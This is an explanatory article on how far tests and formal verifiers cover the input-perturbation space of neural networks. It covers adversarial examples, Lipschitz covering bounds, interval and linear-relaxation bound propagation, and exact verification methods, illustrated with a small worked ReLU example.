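# How much of a neural network's input-perturbation space do tests and proofs cover?

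## Perturbations, stability, robustness and test sets

An artificial neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable weights, which training sets from example data. Once the weights are fixed, the network is a mathematical function f that always gives the same output for the same input. In an image classifier, the input x is a list of pixel brightnesses, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the output is one score per class (ship, deer and so on). The class with the highest score is the answer. In a steering network, the output may be a single number, the steering angle. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the usual construction, in which the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear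 function to every result. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Freezing the weights matters because a test result or proof applies to one particular set of weights. Some networks keep learning in service, and once their weights change, earlier results may no longer hold. In aviation, the *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rules out such systems for now.

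Developers evaluate a frozen network mostly by running it on a test set, a finite collection of original or altered inputs for which they can judge the output. Each of these inputs has many close variants that the network could just as easily receive in use, such as the same runway in thin fog, the same road recorded by a slightly noisier sensor, the same digit tilted by two degrees, or the same picture after an attacker has slightly changed a few pixels. A good score on the test set may not carry over to these variants, and the best-known evidence for this is more than a decade old.

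### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would move each one into a different class. They report success for every sample on all the networks they studied, with changes a person could hardly see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Their results contradicted an assumption that had seemed safe until then, that a network which classifies an image correctly will also correctly classify images very close to it.

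Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial distortion with random noise on a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An average adversarial distortion of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on the 0 to 1 scale) was enough to make the network misclassify every training image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise at 0.3 caused 5% errors. Someone who tested this network only with random noise would have thought it very robust. The researchers describe the adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image seldom hits.

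### Perturbation sets

To judge whether a network withstands perturbations, we must first define which ones count. The perturbation set of an input x, written P(x), contains all the altered versions of x that the network is required to handle. Most of the literature describes this set in one of two ways.

A norm-bounded set limits how far the altered input may lie from the original. In the most common version, every pixel may move by at most a fixed amount ε, independently of the others:

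P(x) = { x' : |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

Researchers call this an ε-ball, although geometrically it is a box. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so with ε = 0.1 the box has 784 dimensions. Just the images in which every pixel sits at its upper or lower limit number 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. (A digital camera rounds brightness to a limited number of levels, so strictly speaking the set of possible photographs is finite. This is no help to a tester.)

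A parametric set describes the change by one or a few physically meaningful numbers. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, give the example of a car photograph and all its rotations by up to 5 degrees. For fog, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, render the same road from the same camera position in a driving simulator, once in clear air and once in fog, and then blend the two frames:

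x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The image is clear at s = 0 and has the full fog at s = 1, and the single number s identifies each image in the set. The intermediate images are pixel blends, so the one at s = 0.5 may not closely match real fog of half the density.

Fog, blur and darkness change neighbouring pixels together, and Wang and colleagues argue that a ball, which lets each pixel change independently, describes them badly. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a ball large enough to contain the night-time version of a scene also contains images that no camera could form. A parametric set, however, contains very few of the possible images. The fog images above lie on a single line through the space of all images, so a foggy frame with one noisy pixel is outside the set. Any robustness claim is therefore about a particular P(x), and a proof for small pixel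 changes does not apply to nightfall, or vice versa.

### Local stability and local robustness

With the perturbation set fixed, the central property is short. A network is locally stable at x, with tolerance τ, if

for all x' in P(x): |f(x') − f(x)| ≤ τ

In words, no perturbation in the set changes the output by more than τ. The tolerance τ depends on the application. For a steering network, it might be the largest steering error that keeps the car in its lane. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a paper on aviation, describes large output changes caused by small input changes as a major failure mode of machine-learning models. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checks a condition of the same form around each of a controller's training points.

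A classifier's output is a label, so there the natural tolerance is zero. The network is locally robust at x if no perturbation changes the predicted class:

for all x' in P(x): the highest-scoring class at x' is the highest-scoring class at x

Both formulas fit the general scheme in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), where the task is to prove that every input in one specified set leads to an output in another. An input can still satisfy one formula but not the other. If the two leading classes score 0.51 and 0.49, a tiny change in the scores can change the label, but if they score 0.95 and 0.05, the label can stay the same through a much larger change. Local robustness also doesn't imply that the label is correct. A network that labels a picture of a ship and every perturbed version of it as a deer is locally robust at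 that picture.

The word "local" also matters, because no useful classifier can be robust at every input at once, according to an argument by Leino and co-workers that Wang and colleagues relay. A classifier that ever gives two different answers has a boundary between them, and some small perturbation will always change the class of an input close enough to that boundary. One remedy is to let the classifier abstain near its boundaries. Numerical outputs don't have this problem, since an output such as a steering angle can change gradually everywhere.

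Official documents use "stability" and "robustness" in different senses. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards, notes that the meaning of robustness varies with context. ISO (2023), the international standards body, treats stability as one property alongside sensitivity, relevance and reachability, and a later draft (ISO, 2025) defines it as invariant output under specified perturbations. EASA connects stability with fluctuations such as sensor noise and robustness with adverse conditions such as snow. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reserves robustness for inputs near the edge of the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. From here on, as in the two formulas above, stability means a limited change in the output and robustness means an unchanged class.

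### A function that passes four tests

A very small network shows how tests and stability can part company. Let s be the strength of a disturbance, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and let the output be

f(s) = 2·ReLU(s − 0.25) − 4·ReLU(s − 0.5) + 2·ReLU(s − 0.75)

This network has three ReLU units, all of which return zero when s is below 0.25. At 0.25 the first unit switches on and the output rises with slope 2. At 0.5 the second switches on and changes the slope to −2. At 0.75 the third switches on and returns the slope to zero, so the graph is flat except for a triangular peak between 0.25 and 0.75.

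| Strength s | Output f(s) | Units switched on | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | yes |
| 0.25 | 0 | none | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | first | no |
| 0.75 | 0 | first and second | yes |
| 1 | 0 | all three | yes |

If the input is the undisturbed case s = 0 and its perturbation set is the interval from 0 to 1, local stability requires |f(s)| to stay within the tolerance for every s in that interval, because f(0) = 0. A tester who tries 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 gets 0 each time, so f appears not to react to the disturbance.

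With a tolerance of 0.4, all four tests pass, but the property is false because it fails for every s between 0.45 and 0.55, a tenth of the range. With a tolerance of 0.6, the property is true because the tent is only 0.5 high, but the four tests do not establish this. Multiplying the three coefficients by ten raises the peak to 5, more than eight times the tolerance, and leaves all four test outputs at exactly zero, so the test results are the same for a network that meets the requirement and one that badly violates it. Telling the two networks apart requires either more tests or some knowledge of f beyond its values at the tested points, such as its weights or a limit on how fast it can change.

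The example is artificial, but Ghalan and colleagues report a steering policy whose worst case also lies at an intermediate strength, between the conditions they captured.

### Tested points, verified regions and undecided regions

A test determines whether a property holds at one point. If the property fails there, the point is a counterexample, and the property is false for any set that contains it. If the property holds, the test doesn't show whether it also holds at nearby points. An attack is a more purposeful kind of test that searches for a perturbation that breaks the property. Finding none doesn't prove the property, because the search may have missed one.

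A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property for every input in a specified set at once. It returns one of three answers: verified, falsified or undecided. A set with a proof is a verified region. A set with neither a proof nor a known counterexample is an undecided region. Undecided regions are common because a verifier may run out of time or, as Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen explain, may use over-estimates too coarse to prove a property that holds.

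Suppose that in the example, with tolerance 0.4, a verifier proves stability for s from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1 and reaches no result in between. The verified region is then four fifths of the range. In the undecided fifth, half the strengths fail and half are harmless, and the verifier's output doesn't show which are which. A test at s = 0.42 returns 0.34 and passes, but the rest of that fifth remains undecided. A test at s = 0.5 returns 0.5 and fails, so the property is false over the full range, although both proofs remain valid for the outer stretches.

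For norm-bounded sets, the same situation appears as two radii. A proof gives a radius within which no perturbation changes the class, and an attack gives the distance to the nearest adversarial example found so far. The true limit lies between them. Every ball around the image larger than the second radius contains at least one perturbation that changes the class, but most of the images in the ball may still be classified correctly, as they were under random noise in the 2013 experiments. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write the second radius as though every perturbation beyond it changed the class.

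Two scores summarize local robustness over a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved locally robust. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network classifies correctly and that a given attack fails to break. If the verifier is sound and both scores use the same perturbation set, the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and truly robust lies between the two scores. The difference between the scores is the share of test inputs whose robustness remains undecided. Neither score measures robustness around inputs outside the test set.

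### Three meanings of coverage

People say that a test set "covers" something in at least three senses, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Designers would like to know about every relevant input, but Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out that the set of relevant ε-balls has no formal description, so designers check the balls around a test set instead, which gives no guarantee for unseen balls. In their comparison of MNIST test images with their nearest neighbours, even the closest pair differs by 0.33 in at least one pixel, so balls with ε = 0.1 around those images do not touch. Proving every one of these balls robust would still leave the space between them unverified. It is hard to say how much of that space contains digits anyone would write, because there is no formal description of the relevant inputs.

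Coverage also depends on which perturbations the testers apply to each chosen input. ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers that Wang and colleagues describe, applies 15 types of corruption at five severities each, giving 75 altered versions of a picture. It includes no intermediate severities and no mixtures of types. A verifier can cover the intermediate severities by proving a result for a whole range of strengths, but the proof still applies only to the chosen pictures.

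The remaining sense concerns which parts of the network the tests exercise. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers check that their tests have run every line of code. Neuron coverage, the simplest such criterion, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Cofer objects that such structural measures reach 100% too easily for neural networks. The three-unit example supports this objection, since the single test s = 1 switches on every unit and the output there is 0. A stricter criterion might require every combination of on and off units that can occur. The four tests above would not meet it, because none of them switches on only the first unit. A fifth test at s = 0.3 would produce that combination, but its output is 0.1, well within the tolerance of 0.4, so the tests would still miss the failure at 0.5.

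## Mathematical argument: when finitely many tests cover a continuous space

Finitely many tests can prove a property of infinitely many inputs, provided something limits how far the output can move between them. The usual limit is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L · distance(a, b) for all inputs a and b in the set

For a function of one variable, L is an upper bound on the steepness of the graph. The three-unit network with the triangular peak has slopes of 0, 2 and −2, so its smallest valid L is 2.

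### The covering bound

Suppose a tester has run f on a finite set of points, and every point of the perturbation set lies within a distance r of at least one of them. Take any untested point s, and let t be a tested point within r of it. Then

f(s) ≤ f(t) + L·r ≤ (largest tested output) + L·r

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition, and the second holds because f(t) is one of the tested outputs. Since s can be any point in the set, no output exceeds the largest tested output by more than L·r. The same argument applies to |f(x') − f(x)|, which local stability limits.

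In the example with tolerance 0.6, suppose the tester tries the strengths 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Every strength between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of one of these 11 tests. The largest output in these tests is 0.5, at s = 0.5, so no output in the whole range exceeds 0.5 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.6. This proves the property for every strength between 0 and 1.

Eleven tests are more than necessary. The true peak is 0.1 below the tolerance, so a spacing of 0.1 works wherever the grid falls, but two well-placed tests are enough. A test at t rules out violations within a distance of (0.6 − f(t))/2, because the output cannot reach the tolerance over a shorter distance. The output at s = 0.25 is 0, which rules out violations at every strength up to 0.55, and the test at s = 0.75 does the same for every strength from 0.45 upwards. Both are among the four tests that established nothing on their own, but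 combined with L = 2 they prove that no strength violates the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.4, each test covers only 0.2 on either side, which leaves a gap between 0.45 and 0.55, where the failures are.

For a classifier, the function to bound is the lead of the original class, meaning its score minus the highest other score. The class cannot change while the lead is positive, so a test at one input rules out a class change within a radius equal to the lead there divided by the lead's Lipschitz constant. If every score has Lipschitz constant L, the lead's constant is at most 2L. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) gives the bound for a grid, where the smallest value found differs from the true minimum by at most the Lipschitz constant times half the diagonal of a grid cell.

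### The price in many dimensions

Now let the input be an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, and measure distance by the largest change in any one pixel, as in the ε-ball. Testing every combination of eleven values per pixel takes 11⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁸¹⁶, tests. Any arrangement with r = 0.05 needs at least 10⁷⁸⁴ tests, because each test covers a box of side 0.1, whose volume is 10⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the whole space.

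Covering a single ε-ball takes fewer tests than covering all possible images, but the number needed is either one or at least 2⁷⁸⁴, about 10²³⁶. If L·ε is no larger than the tolerance, one test at the centre covers the whole ball. If L·ε is larger, every test clears a radius smaller than ε. Any two corners of the ball differ by 2ε in at least one pixel, so no test can clear both, and each of the 2⁷⁸⁴ corners needs its own test. For norm-bounded sets, then, coverage depends almost entirely on how small an L one can prove valid, and adding tests makes little difference.

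In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Huang and colleagues give full "safety coverage" as an example of a criterion too strong to use, because achieving it is NP-hard (no known method stays fast on the worst cases as the problem grows).

Parametric sets, by contrast, can be tested on a grid when they involve few conditions. Eleven strengths of fog combined with eleven levels of brightness make 121 tests, and six conditions with eleven levels each make about 1.8 million, which a computer can run. Dividing an ODD into cells, as aviation documents discuss, is feasible only because the conditions are few.

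### A Lipschitz constant cannot come from the tests

A tester who estimates L as the steepest slope between any two of the original four tests gets zero. With that estimate, the covering bound wrongly implies that the output is zero everywhere. Multiplying the three coefficients by ten raises the true constant to 20, but the estimate remains zero.

This defect is general. The slope between two tested points can never exceed the true L, so an estimate from tests may be too low, and the covering bound is only guaranteed if the number used is at least L. More tests can raise the estimate, but they don't show whether it has reached L. The 11-point grid happens to give the correct value of 2, but it would also give 2 for a network with an extra spike between 0.8 and 0.9, and L was needed to rule out such spikes.

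The weights give a valid constant. A ReLU never has a slope above 1, so the output of the example changes by at most 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 per unit of s. This limit is safe but four times too large, because the middle unit's contribution partly cancels the others. Using L = 8 shrinks the guaranteed spacing from 0.1 to 0.025 and raises the number of tests from 11 to 41. In 784 dimensions, the same overestimate increases the grid from 10⁸¹⁶ tests to about 10¹²⁶⁴. Verifiers look for tighter limits by calculating what each layer can produce in each region, a method called bound propagation.

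### Grid searches that claim to be exhaustive

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) built a tool that searches a region around an image in fixed steps and checks the class after each one. If it finds a misclassification, the image is unsafe. Otherwise the tool reports the image as safe, which is valid provided the steps are so fine that any class change within a step shows at one of its ends. They call such steps minimal. They concede that computing minimal steps is impractical, and that checking whether given steps are minimal is generally intractable for a deep network.

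Their own demonstration shows why the condition matters. They trained a small network to classify points in the plane as above or below a curve, with an accuracy above 99%. Around the input (3.59, 1.11) they took a square reaching 1 unit in each direction and tested nine points: the centre, the corners and the middles of the sides. All nine had the same class, although the square contained points of the other class. They found a misclassified point only when they searched the values inside the first hidden layer instead. I would read the tool's favourable results on images with this in mind. For an MNIST network with 21,632 values in its first layer, it reported safety for changes to up to 40 of them, but that result rests on an assumed step size.

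A Lipschitz constant L can supply the missing condition, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) states the result as a theorem. Let ℓ be the smallest change in confidence that can accompany a change of class. If the grid step is at most 2ℓ/L and no grid image is adversarial, then the region contains no adversarial examples. The reasoning is the same as for the covering bound. Every image is supposed to lie within half a step of a grid image, and confidence can change by at most ℓ over that distance.

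Two details weaken the guarantee. The theorem defines distance as the sum of the changes in all pixels, so when two or more pixels vary, the centre of a grid cell is more than half a step from every corner (a full step with two pixels). The proof therefore needs a separate condition that the neighbourhoods of the grid images cover the region, which Wicker and colleagues mention only in a remark about other distances. The second problem is that ℓ is zero when taken over all pairs of images, which makes the permitted step zero too. This happens because a network's confidence changes continuously, so two images on opposite sides of a class boundary can have arbitrarily close confidences. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test data, which gives a positive number but repeats the mistake of estimating L from tests. Using the measured lead at each grid point, as in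 the classifier version above, avoids the problem.

Even a sound version would be too large to run. Wicker and colleagues put the number of states in their search at roughly 1,000²⁰ (10⁶⁰) for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for the larger photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. Their software samples this space under a time limit, so in practice it is an effective attack. On 1,000 dashboard images of traffic lights, changing fewer than five of the 37,632 input values on average was enough to change the predicted class.

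### Transformations with finitely many results

Rounding pixels to 256 brightness levels does not make an ε-ball practical to test exhaustively, since there are still 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible 784-pixel images. Rounding helps a great deal when one number controls the whole perturbation. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduces VeriVis, a tool based on this observation.

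When an image rotates, each pixel travels along a circle, and the software rounds its position to the nearest point of the pixel grid. The rounded position changes only when the pixel crosses a line halfway between grid points. VeriVis computes the angles of all these crossings for all pixels. The rotated image stays exactly the same between two neighbouring crossing angles, so one test per interval covers every angle in the range. The method needs no Lipschitz constant and works on black-box networks, including the commercial image-recognition services that Pei and colleagues tested over the internet.

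The number of distinct images depends heavily on the transformation. These are the maximum counts for a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with the average time that VGG-19, a large image classifier, needed to process them on a laptop:

| Transformation | Range | Distinct settings | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion (spreads dark areas) | window of 2 to 5 pixels | 4 | 1.1 |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 levels | 200 | 5 |
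| Contrast | factor 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225 |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | 715 |
| Shear | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | 1,864 |

For erosion, four tests are a complete proof. Pei and colleagues ran four of the transformations that take little computation to test on 100,000 ImageNet pictures with MobileNet, a smaller classifier. Depending on the transformation, between 28.5% and 34.6% of the pictures kept their class at every setting. MobileNet's ordinary accuracy was 70.7%, but the figures are not directly comparable because a picture can keep a wrong class. The rotation results are more informative about test density. Across ten pictures, MobileNet's answer changed on an average of 11,459 rotated versions per picture, about one-eighth of the maximum. For brightness, they found no obvious pattern in which settings failed, so testing only the two extremes and the middle would not have reliably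 shown whether other settings failed.

They also report that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness violations as a gradient-based attack. That comparison makes enumeration look better than it is, because an attack needs to find only one violation to disprove the property.

Combining transformations multiplies the number of images to test. At the speed in the table, testing VGG-19 on one picture at every combination of rotation and brightness would take about 40 hours, and adding contrast would raise that to nearly 150 years. The proof also covers only the images that the software computes. Software that rotates a picture by moving pixels to the nearest grid point can produce only finitely many results, but a camera tilted by one degree records new light, so its picture may not be among them.

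### Covering small pixel changes with larger sets

An attacker who may change only a few pixels, but may set them to any value, has finitely many sets of pixels to choose from and a continuous range of values for each pixel. An MNIST digit has 1.6 × 10¹⁰ possible sets of four pixels, 2.4 × 10¹² of five and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ of six. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) covers all these sets without a separate proof for each.

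Their method, like that of an earlier verifier called Calzone, relies on the fact that if a network keeps its class however 40 particular pixels change, it also keeps its class when only five of those 40 change. One proof for the larger set therefore covers every five-pixel choice inside it. The method then needs a collection of larger sets, called blocks, such that every choice of five pixels falls inside at least one block. In combinatorics, such a collection is known as a covering design.

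A seven-pixel image shows the idea. There are 21 ways to choose two pixels, but these seven blocks of three contain every pair:

{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}

Pixels 2 and 6, for instance, are together in the sixth block. Seven proofs replace 21.

Larger blocks require fewer proofs, but each proof is harder and more likely to fail. When a proof fails, the verifier splits the block into smaller ones that together still contain every five-pixel choice from the original. If a five-pixel block still can't be proved, the verifier uses a slower exact method, so a failed block adds time but leaves no five-pixel choice unchecked. Block size matters a great deal, and Shapira and colleagues estimate a good size for each image by first trying random blocks of many sizes.

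Their improvement is to take a covering for a much larger imaginary image and delete every pixel that the real image lacks. They do this because coverings with very few blocks exist only for special numbers of pixels, and 784 is not one of them. The resulting blocks differ in size, but a verifier can handle that. In one case the imaginary image has 1,508,598 pixels and its covering has the same number of blocks, which average 46 pixels after the deletion. About 1.5 million proofs, plus the splits, replace 2.4 trillion.

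On the images where the property holds, the new verifier, CoVerD, was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. It proved some six-pixel cases within 42 minutes. Each proof covers the whole perturbation set, which no list of individual test images could do, but only for a single image and at most six pixels.

### Do balls around test inputs cover the input space?

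All the proofs so far concern perturbations of one chosen input, and combining thousands of them can still leave almost all of the input space uncovered. Suppose a verifier proved robustness within a ball of radius 0.1 around each of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set. Each ball spans at most 0.2 of the range of each pixel, so its volume is at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. Together the balls fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ of the space of possible images. The balls would need a radius of at least 0.494 to fill half the space, and at a radius of 0.5 every ball contains the same uniformly grey image.

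The standard reply is that volume is the wrong measure, because almost every point in that space looks like television static, which no one will ask the network to read. Huang and colleagues relay the argument that natural images and sounds lie on a manifold, a curved surface within the larger space where fewer coordinates are enough to specify a point. If handwritten digits needed only four coordinates, 11 values of each would make 14,641 combinations, roughly the size of the test set, but ten coordinates would make 26 billion. The reply is surely right about the static, but it works only if the number of coordinates is small. In the version Huang and colleagues relay, the surface itself is high-dimensional, and only the individual features on it are simpler.

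It also requires the test inputs to lie densely on that surface. If every clean input lies within r of some test input, and perturbations add at most ε, every perturbed input lies within r + ε of a test input, so proofs of radius r + ε would cover them all. For MNIST, the closest pair of images in Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's comparison differs by 0.33 in at least one pixel. If new digits are about as far from the test images as those images are from one another, covering their perturbations at ε = 0.1 would take proofs of radius at least 0.43.

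Checking the density directly requires a formal description of the relevant inputs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, add that a claim of robustness over all inputs requires an oracle that gives the correct class of every recognisable image. The weaker claim that most future inputs lie near a tested one is probabilistic and depends on how the test inputs were drawn.

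Liu and colleagues propose to verify each input when it arrives instead. Their system computes a radius around the input within which the class provably stays the same, and rejects the input if the radius is too small. On one MNIST network, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 75% of the ordinary misclassified images and between 95% and 100% of the adversarial ones, depending on the attack. It also rejected 3% of the correctly classified images. These figures come from the first 100 images of each kind. On a less accurate network for small colour photographs, the radius hardly distinguished correctly classified images from those produced by one common attack. The approach removes the need to cover the space in advance, but an input can pass the check and still be misclassified.

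### Class separation and the choice of radius

Larger balls cover more, but the distance between classes limits how large they can sensibly be. Suppose two images with different correct labels are a distance D apart. If the balls around them have radius D/2 or more, both contain the image halfway between them. Local robustness would require the classifier to give that image both labels, so no classifier can be correct and robust at both original images. A failure at that radius results from the requirement, so it isn't evidence of a flaw in the network.

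If 0.33 is the smallest distance between any two of the MNIST images compared, a radius below 0.165 cannot cause such a conflict among them. A larger radius can cause one only if some of the close pairs have different labels. The radius of 0.43 from the density argument may therefore be impossible for any network to achieve on some pairs of digits.

Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, account for this limit in a testing method. They state one robustness claim for many inputs, with a ball of the same radius around each. No network can satisfy this claim if two balls with different labels overlap, so their tool treats the overlap as a region of uncertain class and does not report misclassifications there as faults. A tool that examines one input at a time cannot detect the overlap and may report a fault where the class should change.

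The safeguard depends on which labelled images are available. Even when two balls do not overlap, a true class boundary may run through one of them if nobody has collected an example from the other side. A sparse test set produces few overlaps, so it makes a large radius look safer than it is.

Class separation also affects the number of tests. If the lead of the original class falls from 0.9 at one image to −0.9 at another a distance D away, it drops by 1.8, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1.8/D, or about 5.5 when D = 0.33. A network that is confident on both sides of a narrow gap must be steep somewhere in between, and each test in that steep region covers only a small radius.

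## Formal proof: what a verifier proves around a test input, and what stays undecided

A single Lipschitz constant must hold at the steepest part of a perturbation set, so it overestimates how much the output can change everywhere else. Verifiers avoid this by working on one region at a time. A verifier uses the network's weights to calculate a range containing every output the network can produce for inputs in that region. If the whole range is acceptable, the verifier has proved that the output is acceptable for every input in the region, without running the network on any of them.

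### Interval bound propagation

The simplest version of this calculation, interval bound propagation, starts from the lowest and highest values of the input and works out the lowest and highest values of each later number in turn. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the two ends.

For the three-unit network with tolerance 0.6, local stability requires every output for s between 0 and 1 to lie between −0.6 and 0.6. Starting from the whole interval, the calculation runs as follows:

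| Unit | Input to the ReLU | Output of the ReLU | Contribution to f |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.25 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 1.5 |
| Second | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −2 to 0 |
| Third | −0.75 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 |

Adding up the last column gives outputs from −2 to 2. Every true output lies in that range, but the range is too wide for a proof because the calculation treats the units as if each could receive a different s. An output of 2, for example, would need the first and third units at their maximum, which happens at s = 1, and the second unit at zero, which happens only when s is at most 0.5.

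Cutting the interval into equal pieces and repeating the calculation on each piece reduces this error:

| Number of pieces | Share of the range verified | Part without a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5 to 1 |
| 8 | 87.5% | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 16 | 93.75% | 0.5 to 0.5625 |
| 32 | 100% | none |

With 16 pieces, the proof fails only on the piece from 0.5 to 0.5625. On that piece, the first unit contributes between 0.5 and 0.625, the second between −0.25 and 0, and the third nothing. The computed range is therefore 0.25 to 0.625, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.025, although the true outputs run only from 0.375 to 0.5. The computed maximum is too high because it adds the first unit's value at the right end of the piece to the second unit's value at the left end. Halving the piece lowers the computed maximum to 0.5625 on the left half and 0.5 on the right, which completes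 the proof.

A tighter tolerance requires more pieces. On a piece of width w that starts at s = 0.5, the computed maximum is 0.5 + 2w, so a tolerance of 0.6 allows pieces up to 0.05 wide. A tolerance of 0.51 would need 200 equal pieces. The network meets a tolerance of exactly 0.5, but intervals cannot prove this, however small the pieces.

Splitting the input range into boxes works well for one number but badly for 784, since halving every pixel's range just once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Interval errors also multiply from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a two-step example. If two inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum and their difference each lie between −2 and 2. Adding these two results gives twice the first input, which also lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to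 4. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals instead of a tighter method for some inner layers of MNIST networks, the computed lower bound moved by 5.6 in a four-layer network and by 792 in a six-layer one. Both bounds were still correct, but the second was too loose to be of any use.

### Straight lines instead of intervals

The tighter method is linear relaxation, and its best-known form is an algorithm called CROWN. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input x of a unit can run from a negative value l to a positive value u, then

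λ·x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives a straight-line bound on the output in terms of the original input, so the calculation no longer loses track of the fact that all the units depend on the same s.

For s from 0 to 1, the upper lines of the three units are 0.75s, 0.5s and 0.25s. An upper bound on f uses the upper lines for the first and third units. The second unit has a negative coefficient, so there the bound uses the lower line:

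f(s) ≤ 1.5s − 4λ(s − 0.5) + 0.5s = 2s − 4λ(s − 0.5)

With λ = 0 or λ = 1 the maximum is 2, no better than before. With λ = 0.5 the s terms cancel and the bound is 1 everywhere. The α-CROWN refinement searches for good slopes automatically. The same reasoning gives a lower bound of −0.5, so the range is now −0.5 to 1. This proves the lower half of the requirement in one step but leaves the upper half undecided.

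Cutting the interval in half completes the proof. The straight-line bound is f(s) ≤ s on the left half and f(s) ≤ 1 − s on the right half, and neither exceeds 0.5. This takes two pieces instead of 32, and it also proves the tolerance of exactly 0.5, which interval bounds could not.

### Branch and bound, and exact methods

In branch and bound, the verifier bounds a region, splits it only if the bound is too loose, and repeats this on the parts that still lack a proof. In the example, repeated halving with plain interval bounds produces seven final pieces and takes 13 bound calculations.

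For images, verifiers usually split on the state of a unit instead of on a pixel. They analyse the inputs that turn the unit on separately from those that turn it off. (The cut at s = 0.5 does this for the second unit.) Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function and its bounds are exact, so the method always reaches an answer if it has enough time. Such verifiers are called complete. An incomplete verifier stops after the relaxation and returns "undecided" when the bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN, which won the VNN-COMP contest from 2021 to 2024 and again in 2026, tries optimised straight-line bounds first and then branches, bounding thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

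Mixed-integer programming hands the whole search to a general-purpose optimiser. Each ReLU with input x between l and u gets an output variable z, a switch a that must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ x,  z ≤ u·a,  z ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the conditions force z = x, and if a = 0, they force z = 0. This encoding describes the ReLU exactly, unlike the pair of lines. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find, for each rival class, the size of the smallest perturbation at which that class's score equals the original class's score. The smallest of these values is the image's exact robustness radius.

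Another exact approach, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), treats "on" and "off" as logical statements and checks the arithmetic of each combination. NeuralSAT, a verifier of this type, records every combination it finds impossible. In the three-unit network, the second unit cannot be on while the first is off, so one such record removes two of the eight combinations.

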